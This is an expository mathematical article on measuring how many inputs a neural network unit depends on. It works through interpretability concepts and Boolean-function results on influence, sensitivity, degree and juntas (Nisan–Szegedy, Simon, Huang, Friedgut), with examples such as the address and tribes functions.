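# How Many Inputs a Trained Network Unit Depends On

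## What it means for a unit to depend on an input

An artificial neural network turns its input into an output through many intermediate quantities, each computed from earlier ones. A unit is any one of these quantities: the activation of one neuron, a feature the network has learned to represent, or the score it gives to one possible output. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what trained networks compute. They often have to explain units one at a time, and how hard this is depends on how many inputs each unit has. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) starts from the fact that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and researchers hope that only a few of those connections matter.

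The number of inputs a unit depends on affects how easily a person can describe the unit. If it depends on five yes-or-no inputs, a table with 32 rows describes it completely, whether or not it follows a simple rule, and a person can read the table. For 5,000 such inputs, the table would need $2^{5000}$ rows, a number with more than 1,500 digits. A unit with that many inputs can still have a short description, since the rule "answer yes if most inputs are yes" fits on one line for any number of inputs. But somebody has to find such a rule, and there may not be one.

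### What a unit reads

A standard neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$y = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

A common choice of $\phi$ is the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. A threshold unit instead outputs one of two values, depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so in the most literal sense a neuron depends on nearly every input connected to it.

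A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. In a transformer, the usual design, attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons like the one above. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate through a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back into it, and the stream itself does no processing.

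This arrangement makes it unclear what counts as a neuron's input. The number of residual stream coordinates that a neuron reads with a non-zero weight is a poor guide to the computation in an ordinary transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing what the model does, but the number of non-zero weights would change. A more robust measure is the number of earlier neurons and attention heads whose outputs reach the neuron through the stream. Multiplying an earlier component's output weights by the neuron's input weights gives a "virtual weight" between them, even when they are many layers apart. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one. With a 1,000-dimensional stream, a single neuron would have about 100,000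 candidate inputs.

Neurons may also be the wrong things to count. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Many researchers therefore work with features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions across many neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting these directions overlap, provided that few features are active at once. To recover the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues note that the entries it learns depend on the data used to train it, so any count of features also depends on that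 data. Researchers have not settled on features, however. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the entries of sparse autoencoders.

The usual test of whether a unit matters is ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with zero, its mean or some other value and observing what changes downstream. Ablation can also test a circuit, a part of the network that its discoverers claim is enough to carry out some task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) isolated a circuit that determines whether the model closes a string in Python code with a single or a double quotation mark. It consists of two neurons and a few channels of one attention head. The model could still do the task when they froze every node outside the circuit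 at its mean value, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

### Influence, total influence and juntas

The cleanest definitions come from Boolean functions, whose inputs and output each take only two values, written here as $+1$ and $-1$. Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, introduces them as voting rules: $n$ voters each choose one of two options, and the function turns the votes into a result. The influence of voter $i$ is the probability that the result changes when that vote alone flips,

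$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f] = \Pr_x\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right],$$

where $x$ is a random list of votes and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same list with vote $i$ reversed. An input is relevant if its influence is above zero, that is, if there is at least one situation in which flipping it makes a difference.

The total influence of $f$ is the sum of the influences of its inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) defines the sensitivity of $f$ at a particular $x$ as the number of inputs whose flip would change the output at that $x$. Averaging the sensitivity over all $x$ gives the total influence, which is why it is also called average sensitivity. It measures how many inputs are decisive on average, which may be far fewer than the number that are decisive for at least one $x$.

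A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables, and a $k$-junta depends on at most $k$. A function is close to a junta if some junta agrees with it on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. These notions can differ widely, as four functions of 1,001 inputs illustrate. O'Donnell's textbook (2021) gives the influences of the first three and the formula $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ for each voter's influence under majority. The last column is simple arithmetic, with a normal approximation for majority.

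| Function of 1,001 inputs | Relevant inputs | Influence of each | Total influence | Inputs needed to match it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one input | 1 | 1 for the copied input, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 |
| AND (yes only if all are yes) | 1,001 | $2^{-1000}$ | practically 0 | 0 |
| Parity (is the number of yeses even?) | 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Majority | 1,001 | about 0.025 | about 25 | about 905 |

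AND has 1,001 relevant inputs, but a function that ignores them all and always answers "no" is wrong on only one of the $2^{1001}$ possible lists of votes. For parity, if even one input is left out, the best guess from the rest is right exactly half the time. For majority, each vote has little influence and the total influence is small compared with 1,001, but no function of a small subset of the votes approximates it closely.

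A $k$-junta has total influence of at most $k$, since at most $k$ inputs can be decisive at once. Friedgut's theorem gives a partial converse, that a Boolean function with low total influence is close to a junta, though the junta may be exponentially larger than the total influence. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) states this theorem and sharpens it for threshold functions.

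O'Donnell defines the influence of an input on a real-valued function as the average of $\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{change}\right)^2$, where the change is the difference in output between the input's two settings. This equals the probability above when the outputs are $\pm1$, and it equals the squared weight, $w_i^2$, when the function is a weighted sum of $\pm1$ inputs. For real-valued functions, closeness to a junta is measured by mean squared error instead of the fraction of disagreements.

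### Which inputs, how exactly, on which occasions

A claim that a neuron depends on twelve inputs could refer to its direct inputs, which are the quantities it receives from preceding layers, or to network inputs, which are the tokens, pixels or bits given to the whole network. Either count can be larger. A neuron may have three direct inputs that each depend on a hundred tokens, or thousands that all depend on a single token. If every unit has few direct inputs, the number of network inputs it can depend on is also limited, but this limit grows quickly with depth. With five direct inputs per unit and ten layers, the limit is $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

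Exact dependence counts every relevant input, however rarely it matters. Approximate dependence counts only the inputs needed to predict the unit's output to within a stated error. AND in the table above has an exact count of 1,001 and an approximate count of zero, so reporting only one number would mislead some readers.

A unit can also depend on far fewer inputs in one text than it does across all texts. For example, a unit might read 5,000 features, one for each of 5,000 cities, and switch on when the text mentions any of them. In a sentence about Lyon, removing the Lyon feature switches the unit off and removing the other 4,999 does nothing. The unit's local dependence is therefore on one input, although its global dependence is on 5,000. The local count also varies with the kind of change tested. In a sentence that mentions no city, ablating features to zero has no effect, but switching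 any one of them on would activate the unit, so the local count is zero under ablation and 5,000 under flipping.

Studies of circuits often consider dependence across one task, which is broader than a single example but narrower than the whole data distribution. In the post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, leogao (2025) calls the circuits his team found "global rather than datapoint dependent". Each circuit does serve every example of its task, but other inputs may matter to the same neurons on other tasks.

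Every approximate count assumes a distribution over inputs. The definition of influence includes one, since $x$ is random, and the usual choice makes every input an independent fair coin. O'Donnell concedes that this is a somewhat unrealistic model of voters, and Minzer says so more bluntly. It is a worse model of text. The choice of distribution can reverse a conclusion about the same function. For example, AND with 20 fair-coin inputs outputs "yes" about once in a million cases, so a constant "no" is an excellent approximation. If each input is instead "yes" 95% of the time, the output is "yes" in 36% of cases, each input is decisive in 38% of cases, and the total influence rises from almost nothing to about 7.5. Ablation also assumes a distribution, though less visibly, because a mean activation is averaged over some body of data, which for Gao and colleagues was the pretraining data.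 An exact count needs only a list of the inputs that can occur.

### One unit with 1,000 inputs

Take a unit that adds up 1,000 independent inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One input has weight 1 and the other 999 have weight 0.03:

$$S = x_1 + 0.03\,(x_2 + x_3 + \dots + x_{1000}).$$

In the exact sense, $S$ depends on all 1,000 inputs. Flipping $x_1$ always changes $S$ by 2, and flipping any other input always changes it by 0.06, so the local and global counts agree.

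One approximate count is the number of inputs needed to account for a given share of the variance of $S$, such as 90%. Because the inputs are independent, the variance is the sum of the squared weights, $1 + 999 \times 0.0009 = 1.8991$. The large input accounts for $1/1.8991$ of this, or about 53%, and each small input accounts for less than 0.05%. Reaching 90% therefore takes the large input and 788 of the small ones, 789 in all. Keeping only the large input because its weight is 33 times any other would lose almost half of the variance.

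A popular summary gives a very different answer. The participation ratio of the squared weights is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}.$$

The formula is better known with the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix in place of the squared weights, where it measures how many dimensions a system's activity occupies. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains why the ratio can be read as a count. If $D$ of the terms are similar in size and much larger than the rest, the ratio is close to $D$. For the unit above, it is $1.8991^2 / 1.0008$, or about 3.6. But no set of three or four inputs accounts for even 53.2% of the variance, and it takes 789 inputs to account for 90%.

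The discrepancy comes from the fourth powers. Together the 999 small inputs add 0.8991 to the sum of squares but only 0.0008 to the sum of fourth powers, so the denominator comes almost entirely from the large input. If the small inputs were split into a million smaller ones with the same combined variance, the ratio would still be about 3.6. The ratio is much more informative when the many small inputs contribute little variance in total. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of ten dimensions, two of which carry 95% of the variance, and suggests an effective number close to two. If the variance is even within each group, the ratio is 2.2, which roughly agrees with the variance threshold. A participation ratio can therefore be read as the approximate number of inputs that suffice only after checking that the remaining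 inputs add up to little variance.

The ratio's meaning also depends on which quantities go into the formula. Squared weights represent contributions to the variance only when the inputs are independent and have equal variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which applies the ratio to the sizes of neurons' outgoing weights, observes that multiplying all of them by one constant leaves it unchanged. But multiplying a single ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten can change the ratio, even though the network still computes the same function. The paper therefore checks its results in two ways that this rescaling does not affect, by weighting each neuron by its average activation and by removing neurons in turn. For the same baseline networks, the two checks give 0.343 and 0.422, on a scale where 1 means all neurons contribute equally.

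The example also depends on the inputs being independent. Suppose the 999 small inputs always take the same value as one another, while the weights stay as they are. Their joint contribution is then $\pm 29.97$, and the large input's share of the variance falls to about 0.1%. Any one of the small inputs is enough to predict $S$ almost perfectly, despite its small weight.

If the inputs are again independent and we keep only the sign of $S$, as a threshold unit would, all 1,000 inputs are still relevant because each can tip a close result. But $x_1$ alone predicts the sign about 86% of the time (a plain normal approximation gives 85%), since the small inputs must oppose it by a margin of at least 35 to change the sign. Measured by agreement, a function of one variable is therefore a fair approximation to a unit that earlier needed 789 inputs. The total influence of the thresholded unit is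 still about 15, of which $x_1$ supplies only 0.72.

Part of this simplicity is real, and part comes from changing the measure. Taking the sign discards how far $S$ is from zero, and the small inputs mostly change that distance without changing the sign. A coin toss would also agree with the sign half the time, so 86% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The input $x_1$ accounts for 52% of the variance of the two-valued output, almost exactly its share of the variance of $S$.

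## Worst-case sensitivity and the exact number of relevant inputs

The thresholded unit with 1,000 inputs has a total influence of about 15, even though all its inputs are relevant. Total influence is an average and cannot limit the exact number of relevant inputs, so the known limits use worst-case sensitivity. They hold for Boolean functions and apply to the number of all relevant inputs, whether direct inputs or network inputs.

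### Four worst-case measures

The sensitivity at a point is the number of inputs that are decisive there. Total influence is the average sensitivity over all points, and maximum sensitivity, written $s$, is the largest. For AND with 1,001 inputs, the average is practically zero but the maximum is 1,001, because when every input is "yes", changing any one of them changes the result. For majority with the same number of inputs, the maximum is 501, which occurs when the vote is 501 to 500 and each vote on the winning side is decisive.

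A certificate at a point is a set of inputs whose values at that point determine the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The certificate size $C$ of a function is the size of the smallest certificate at the point where that size is largest. At a given point, the smallest certificate can be much larger than the sensitivity. In a majority vote of 900 to 101, no single vote is decisive, but a certificate still needs 501 of the 900. Every input that is decisive at a point belongs to every certificate at that point, since flipping an input outside a certificate cannot change the output. Maximum sensitivity is therefore at most $C$.

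A decision tree computes the function by reading one input at a time, choosing each input based on the values already read. Its depth is the number of inputs it reads in the worst case, and the depth of a function is the depth of its shallowest tree. The values read along any path form a certificate, so $C$ is at most the function's depth.

If we write the two values as 0 and 1, exactly one polynomial without squares or higher powers agrees with the function everywhere. The degree $d$ is the number of variables in that polynomial's largest term. For example, AND of two inputs is $x_1x_2$ and OR is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so both have degree 2. The degree is also at most the depth. Writing the values as $\pm1$ changes the coefficients but not the degree.

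### How degree limits the count

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved in 1994 that a Boolean function of degree $d$ has at most $d\,2^{d-1}$ relevant inputs. Wellens (2019) outlines their two-part proof in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*.

One half of the argument shows that no relevant input can have a very small influence. For a relevant input $i$, let $p$ be the function with $x_i = 1$ minus the function with $x_i = 0$. Then $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$ in the other inputs. It is not identically zero, and it is non-zero exactly where input $i$ is decisive. If $p$ contains a variable $x_1$, write $p = x_1q + r$, where $q$ and $r$ do not contain $x_1$. Wherever $q$ is non-zero, $p$ takes different values at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, so at least one of the two is non-zero. The fraction of points where $p$ is non-zero is therefore at least half the fraction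 where $q$ is non-zero, and $q$ has lower degree than $p$. After at most $d-1$ such steps only a non-zero constant remains, so input $i$ is decisive on at least a fraction $2^{1-d}$ of all points.

The other half shows that the influences cannot add up to much. In $\pm1$ form the function is a sum of products of inputs, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Total influence equals the sum of these squares, each multiplied by the number of variables in its term. Since no term has more than $d$ variables, the total is at most $d$. With $n$ relevant inputs,

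$$n \cdot 2^{1-d} \;\le\; \sum_i \mathrm{Inf}_i[f] \;\le\; d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \le d\,2^{d-1}.$$

For $d = 3$, each relevant input has influence at least 1/4 and the influences sum to at most 3, so there are at most 12 relevant inputs.

Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, removed the factor $d$ and proved that at most $6.614 \cdot 2^d$ inputs are relevant. Instead of using influence, they give each relevant input the weight $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the size of the largest term containing it. They then fix the values of at most $d^3$ inputs, including at least one from every term of size $d$. This lowers the degree, and on average the total weight of the remaining inputs does not fall. The largest possible total weight at degree $d$ therefore exceeds the largest at degree $d-1$ by at most $d^3/2^d$. These increases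 have a finite sum, so the total weight stays below the same constant for every degree.

Wellens reduced the constant to 4.416 and then, in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (Wellens, 2020), to 4.394. *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) still cites 4.394 as the latest improvement. The newer formulas improve on Nisan and Szegedy's only at higher degrees. At $d = 3$ they give limits of 52 and 35 inputs, while Nisan and Szegedy's gives 12. Wellens's method first gives a lower limit at degree 8, with 1,008 inputs compared with 1,024. At degree 20 the limits are about 4.6 million and 10.5 million.

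No cleverer proof could remove the exponential growth. A decision tree that asks about a different input at every node has $2^d - 1$ relevant inputs and degree $d$. Chiarelli and colleagues do somewhat better, starting from the function

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\,u + \frac{a-b}{2}\,v,$$

in which all four inputs are $\pm1$. If $a$ and $b$ agree, the output is $a$ times $u$, and if they differ it is $a$ times $v$. The degree is 2 and all four inputs are relevant, exactly as many as Nisan and Szegedy allow. Putting a separate copy of the whole function in place of $u$ and another in place of $v$ gives degree 3 and ten relevant inputs, so the true maximum for degree 3 lies between 10 and 12.

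### Simon's bound

In 1983, in work on parallel computing, Hans-Ulrich Simon had already proved a limit on the number of relevant inputs in terms of maximum sensitivity. His theorem implies that a parallel computer needs time at least on the order of $\log\log n$ to compute a function with $n$ relevant inputs, even with unlimited processors. Prūsis and Vihrovs (2024) restate his proof in *Boolean Functions with Minimal Spectral Sensitivity*. The proof again shows that no relevant input can have a tiny influence.

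Suppose that flipping input $i$ changes the output at some point, and consider the pair formed by that point and its flipped version. At each point in the pair, at most $s$ inputs change the output when flipped, and $i$ is one of them. At least $n-2s+1$ other inputs can therefore each be flipped at both points without changing either output, and each such flip gives another pair whose outputs differ. Repeating this step from each new pair builds a set in which every pair has at least $n-2s+1$ neighbours. Simon proved that any such set has at least $2^{n-2s+1}$ members. There are $2^{n-1}$ pairs in all, so input $i$ has influence at least $4^{1-s}$. The influences sum to the average sensitivity, which is at most the maximum $s$, so $n \le s\,4^{s-1}$.

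Simon's theorem is usually stated with the looser bound $s\,4^s$, which gives 192 for $s = 3$. The sharper form, which Wellens also proves, gives 48. He also bounds the number of relevant inputs by $\tfrac12 \cdot 4^C$, where $C$ is the certificate size. The table sets each measure to 3.

| Measure equal to 3 | Relevant inputs, at most | Relevant inputs in a known example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree depth | 7 | 7 |
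| Degree | 12 | 10 |
| Certificate size | 32 | 10 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 48 | 10 |

The theorem gives only a weak lower bound, even when a function has many relevant inputs. Elhage and colleagues estimated that a neuron halfway up a large transformer has about 100,000 candidate inputs. If all of them were two-valued and relevant, Simon's bound would imply only that at least eight are decisive for some setting of the inputs.

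### The address function

The address function has 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits. The address bits encode a number from 0 to 1,023, and the output is the data bit with that number. For any given input, it is enough to read 11 bits, the ten address bits and the data bit they select. The other 1,023 data bits could all change without affecting the output. But every data bit is selected by some address, so the function depends on all 1,034 inputs.

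All four measures equal 11. A decision tree reads the ten address bits and then the data bit they select. The polynomial has one term for each address, and each term multiplies ten address factors by one data bit. Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues note in *Smooth Boolean Functions are Easy* that the sensitivity of such functions is one more than the number of address bits. Sensitivity reaches 11 here when the selected data bit differs from all ten data bits that could be selected by flipping a single address bit.

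At degree 11, Nisan and Szegedy's bound allows 11,264 relevant inputs and Wellens's about 9,000, so the address function is within a factor of nine of the best limit. Each further address bit adds one to every measure and doubles the number of data bits. Wellens observes that almost all of an address function's variables are never sensitive together, since at most one data bit at a time can change the output. The function can therefore have low sensitivity everywhere and still depend on many inputs.

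A researcher who studied this function one occasion at a time would be misled about how many inputs it depends on. Each occasion has a complete and correct explanation in terms of 11 inputs, but 100 random occasions would reveal at most 110 of the 1,034. It would take about 7,700 occasions on average for every data bit to be selected at least once. The unseen bits are not negligible, since matching the output 90% of the time requires 830 inputs.

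A variant called the monotone address function shows that Simon's bound is also close to the best possible. Its output is 0 when fewer than half of the address bits are 1, 1 when more than half are, and the data bit assigned to that address pattern when exactly half are. Four address bits have six patterns with exactly half ones, so the function has ten inputs in all, with sensitivity and certificate size 3, as in the table. With 20 address bits there are 184,756 data bits, but at most 11 inputs are decisive at once. Simon's bound requires at least nine for a function with that many relevant inputs.

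### Huang's theorem

Simon's bound limits how many inputs matter overall. It left open a question about single occasions: if few inputs are ever decisive, do a few inputs always suffice to settle the output? Nisan and Szegedy asked this in terms of block sensitivity, the largest number of separate groups of inputs such that flipping any one group changes the output. For almost thirty years the best general answer was exponential in $s$. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled the matter by proving

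$$s \ge \sqrt{d}.$$

The proof turns the question into one about a cube. Choose a largest term of the polynomial and fix all inputs outside it, which leaves a function of $d$ inputs that still has degree $d$. Its $2^d$ points are the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, and an edge joins two corners that differ in one input. Now multiply the output by the parity of the inputs, with both written as $\pm1$. Because the function has full degree, the product takes one of its two values on more than half of the corners. Call that set $H$. Neighbouring corners have opposite parity, so if both lie in $H$, the original function must differ between them. The sensitivity at a corner of $H$ is therefore the number of its neighbours in $H$. (Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had found this translation in 1992.)

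What remained was to show that some corner of $H$ has at least $\sqrt d$ neighbours in $H$. Huang attached a plus or minus sign to each edge of the cube, using the matrices

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_d = \begin{bmatrix}A_{d-1}&I\\I&-A_{d-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

A short induction gives $A_d^2 = dI$, so the eigenvalues are $\sqrt d$ and $-\sqrt d$, each with multiplicity $2^{d-1}$. The eigenvectors for $\sqrt d$ span a subspace with half of the full dimension, and the vectors that are zero outside $H$ form one with more than half, so the two subspaces share a non-zero vector. (Huang uses a theorem about the eigenvalues of submatrices here, but counting dimensions gives the same result.) At the corner where this vector has its largest entry in absolute value, multiplying by the matrix gives $\sqrt d$ times that entry. The result is also a sum of the entries at neighbouring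 corners in $H$, each with a plus or minus sign. None of those entries is larger in absolute value, so the corner has at least $\sqrt d$ neighbours in $H$.

The AND of three ORs, each with three inputs of its own, has sensitivity 3 and degree 9, so the inequality holds with equality here.

Huang's theorem helps to limit certificate size, but it does not improve the limit on the number of relevant inputs. For $s = 3$ it gives a degree of at most 9, from which Nisan and Szegedy's bound allows 2,304 inputs, far more than the 48 allowed by Simon's bound. Wellens combines the theorem with earlier results to show that certificate size is at most about $0.82\,s^5 + s$. Simon's bound also limits certificate size, since a certificate never needs more inputs than the function has, and Wellens's limit is the stronger of the two only from $s = 7$ upwards. A function in which few inputs are decisive on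 any one occasion therefore has a fairly short sufficient explanation each time, though the address function shows that these explanations may involve different inputs on different occasions.

### Why trained units rarely qualify

All these theorems require a small maximum sensitivity, and changing a unit's output at a single point can make it large. A unit that has 1,000 two-valued inputs and copies the first has one relevant input, sensitivity 1 and degree 1. Suppose its output is reversed for just one of the $2^{1000}$ input combinations. At that combination, flipping the first input no longer changes the output, but flipping any of the other 999 does. The sensitivity rises to 999, and the degree and the number of relevant inputs both rise to 1,000. Random testing would almost certainly miss the difference, because it affects only one of about $10^{301}$ combinations.

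Ordinary units can reach a high sensitivity without an unusual input. The unit that switches on for any of 5,000 cities has a sensitivity of 5,000 on every text that mentions none of them. The thresholded unit with 1,000 inputs reaches a sensitivity of 517 when its large input is positive and 517 of the small ones are negative, which puts the sum just below zero. At sensitivities this high, Simon's bound allows far more inputs than either unit has.

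Testing can show that a maximum is large but not that it is small. If a search finds a point with 40 decisive inputs, then $s$ is at least 40, but if it finds no such point, $s$ could still be 40 or more. Degree is no easier to check, because the coefficient of the term with all $n$ inputs is an alternating sum of the outputs at all $2^n$ points.

The proofs need every combination of inputs, including those that cannot occur. Simon's argument moves from one pair of points to the next by flipping inputs freely, which real data may not allow. Suppose that exactly one of the 5,000 city features is active in every text. Flipping a single feature never turns one possible text into another, so the sensitivity over possible texts is zero, even though the unit may treat each city differently. Chiarelli and colleagues mention a partial remedy by Yuval Filmus and Ferdinand Ihringer. If the number of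 active inputs is fixed, the limit by degree still holds as long as there are enough active and inactive inputs. The minimum for each grows exponentially with the degree, so one active feature is too few.

The limit is also weaker when inputs have more than two levels. Valyuzhenich proves that if each input has $q$ levels, the largest possible number of relevant inputs grows like $q^d$ instead of $2^d$. For example, an input with 256 levels can select one of 256 other inputs, so a function of degree 2 can depend on 257 inputs, compared with at most four when inputs have two levels. If the output can be any real number, there is no limit even at degree 1, because a sum has degree 1 and depends on every input in it, however many there are.

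Gopalan and colleagues study functions that are close to having low sensitivity. Suppose a function agrees with one of sensitivity $s$ on all but a fraction $2^{-cs}$ of points, for a certain constant $c$. Their algorithm can then recover the low-sensitivity function's value at any chosen point with 99% probability by taking repeated majority votes over nearby points. For the copying unit with one altered combination, it would recover the plain copy. Simon's bound applies to that copy, which has one relevant input, and not to the unit, which has 1,000.

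## Low total influence and approximation by a function of few inputs

Reversing the copying unit's output at one of its $2^{1000}$ input combinations raised the exact number of relevant inputs from 1 to 1,000, but it changes the total influence by less than $10^{-297}$. A limit based on total influence can therefore survive rare exceptions, as long as its conclusion also allows a few errors. Friedgut (1998), in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates*, proved such a limit. If a Boolean function has total influence $I$, then for any $\varepsilon$ some function of at most

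$$2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$$

variables agrees with it on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The $O$ hides a constant factor that is the same for every function. The total number of inputs does not appear in the limit, so it applies equally to direct inputs and to network inputs. It is a limit on approximate dependence over all occasions, with every input an independent fair coin.

### Functions as sums of parities

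The proof uses the same sum of products of inputs as Nisan and Szegedy's, with all values written as $\pm1$:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

This is the Fourier expansion of $f$. Each product is a parity, since its sign depends only on whether an even or odd number of the inputs in $S$ are $-1$. The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f(x)$ times that product, so it measures the correlation between $f$ and the parity. For example, the majority of three inputs is $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$.

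The weight of a term is the square of its coefficient. The weights add up to 1, and the influence of input $i$ is the total weight of the terms that contain $x_i$. In the majority function of three inputs, each input appears in two terms of weight 1/4, so its influence is 1/2.

To approximate $f$ using only the inputs in a set $J$, we can drop every term that contains an input outside $J$. This leaves the average of $f$ over the inputs outside $J$. The average is usually not $\pm1$, so we take its sign. Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, show that the sign disagrees with $f$ on a fraction of input settings that is at most half the total weight of the dropped terms. So we only need to find a small set $J$ for which the dropped terms have little weight.

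### The proof

Let $J$ be the set of inputs whose influence is at least some cutoff $\tau$. The influences add up to $I$, so $J$ has at most $I/\tau$ members.

The dropped terms with more than $k$ variables have total weight at most $I/k$, because the total influence counts each term's weight once per variable.

The harder part is to bound the smaller terms that contain some input outside $J$. Each input outside $J$ has low influence, but there may be so many that their influences add up to nearly $I$. We need to show that an input with very low influence gets most of that influence from large terms, which the previous step already bounded.

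For an input $i$, let $D_if$ be half the difference between $f$ with $x_i = 1$ and $f$ with $x_i = -1$. Its expansion consists of the terms of $f$ that contain $x_i$, with $x_i$ removed. $D_if$ is $\pm1$ where input $i$ is decisive and zero elsewhere, so if the influence of input $i$ is tiny, $D_if$ is nonzero at only a tiny fraction of points.

Polynomials of low degree cannot be this spiky, and hypercontractivity makes that precise. In one form, used by Eldan, Kindler and colleagues (2022), in *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler*, a polynomial $g$ of degree $d$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[g^4] \le 9^d\,(\mathbb{E}[g^2])^2$. If $g$ takes only the values 0 and $\pm1$, this gives a weaker form of the fact behind the limit by degree, with $9^{-d}$ instead of $2^{-d}$ as the smallest possible fraction of non-zero points. Friedgut's theorem needs a version that applies to functions of any degree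 and gives less importance to large terms:

$$\sum_S 3^{-|S|}\,\hat g(S)^2 \;\le\; \left(\mathbb{E}\,|g|^{4/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The next step replaces $g$ with $D_if$ and requires a two-valued output. Because $|D_if|$ is always 0 or 1, raising it to the power 4/3 changes nothing, so its average is the influence and the right-hand side is $\mathrm{Inf}_i^{3/2}$. Kindler and Hafets's (2008) lecture notes, *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Functions, and applications in CS*, use the same fact with slightly different exponents. If a flip changed the output by the same small amount every time, as in a weighted sum, the right-hand side would be $\mathrm{Inf}_i$ and this step would not improve the bound.

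A term of $f$ with at most $k$ variables has at most $k-1$ after removing $x_i$. The terms of this size that contain $x_i$ therefore weigh at most $3^{k-1}\,\mathrm{Inf}_i^{3/2}$ in total. For an input with influence $10^{-6}$ and $k = 5$, this is $8.1 \times 10^{-8}$, so at least 92% of its influence comes from terms with more than five variables. Adding up over all inputs outside $J$, whose influences are all below $\tau$, gives

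$$\sum_{i \notin J} 3^{k-1}\,\mathrm{Inf}_i^{3/2} \;\le\; 3^{k-1}\sqrt{\tau}\; I.$$

Choosing $k = I/\varepsilon$ keeps the weight of the large terms below $\varepsilon$, and a small enough $\tau$ does the same for the small terms. The dropped terms then have total weight at most $2\varepsilon$, so the approximation is wrong on at most an $\varepsilon$ fraction of inputs. It uses at most $I/\tau = 9^{k-1}I^3/\varepsilon^2$ variables, which is $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$.

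### What the limit is in numbers

For $I = 1$ and 90% agreement, this calculation allows about 39 billion variables. The usual textbook calculation leaves out Kindler and Safra's factor of one half, so each of the two weights must stay below 0.05 instead of 0.1, which doubles $k$ to 20 and raises the limit to about $5 \times 10^{20}$. The explicit cutoff in *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) gives about $5 \times 10^{11}$, and Kindler and Safra quote Friedgut's limit as $9^{I/\varepsilon}$, or 3.5 billion. Adjusting the exponents and dividing the error unevenly between large and small terms brings the limit down to about 2.6 million.

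These numbers differ by a factor of more than $10^{14}$ for the same functions, and they are far too high for many of them. For example, if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, a function with total influence 1 can only copy one input or its opposite. (It has no constant term, and its weights add up to 1 both before and after each is multiplied by the number of variables in its term, so every term must have a single variable.) The theorem guarantees that a finite number of inputs is enough, but its limit is not an estimate of how many are needed.

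The bound can also be too weak to exclude anything. Elhage and colleagues' neuron halfway up a large transformer has about 100,000 candidate inputs. For 90% agreement, $9^{I/\varepsilon}$ is below 100,000 only if the total influence is below about 0.52. A Boolean function's variance is never more than its total influence, so a function with total influence that low gives the same answer at least 84% of the time. The thresholded unit with 1,000 inputs has a total influence of about 15, so its limit would be around $10^{143}$ inputs, even though a single input predicts that unit 86% of the time. A much lower limit applies to threshold units, and the next section covers it.

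### The tribes function

A better proof could reduce the constants but not avoid the exponential growth for Boolean functions in general. The standard example is the tribes function. It divides the voters into equal groups, called tribes, and outputs "yes" if every voter in at least one tribe votes "yes".

With 710 tribes of ten voters, the answer is "yes" about half the time. A voter is decisive only if the other nine members of their tribe all vote "yes" and no other tribe votes "yes" unanimously, which happens about once in 1,000 votes. The total influence of all 7,100 voters is about 6.9, compared with 67 for a majority vote of roughly the same size. If each tribe has 11 voters instead, balancing the vote takes 1,420 tribes. The number of voters more than doubles to 15,620, but the total influence rises only to about 7.6.

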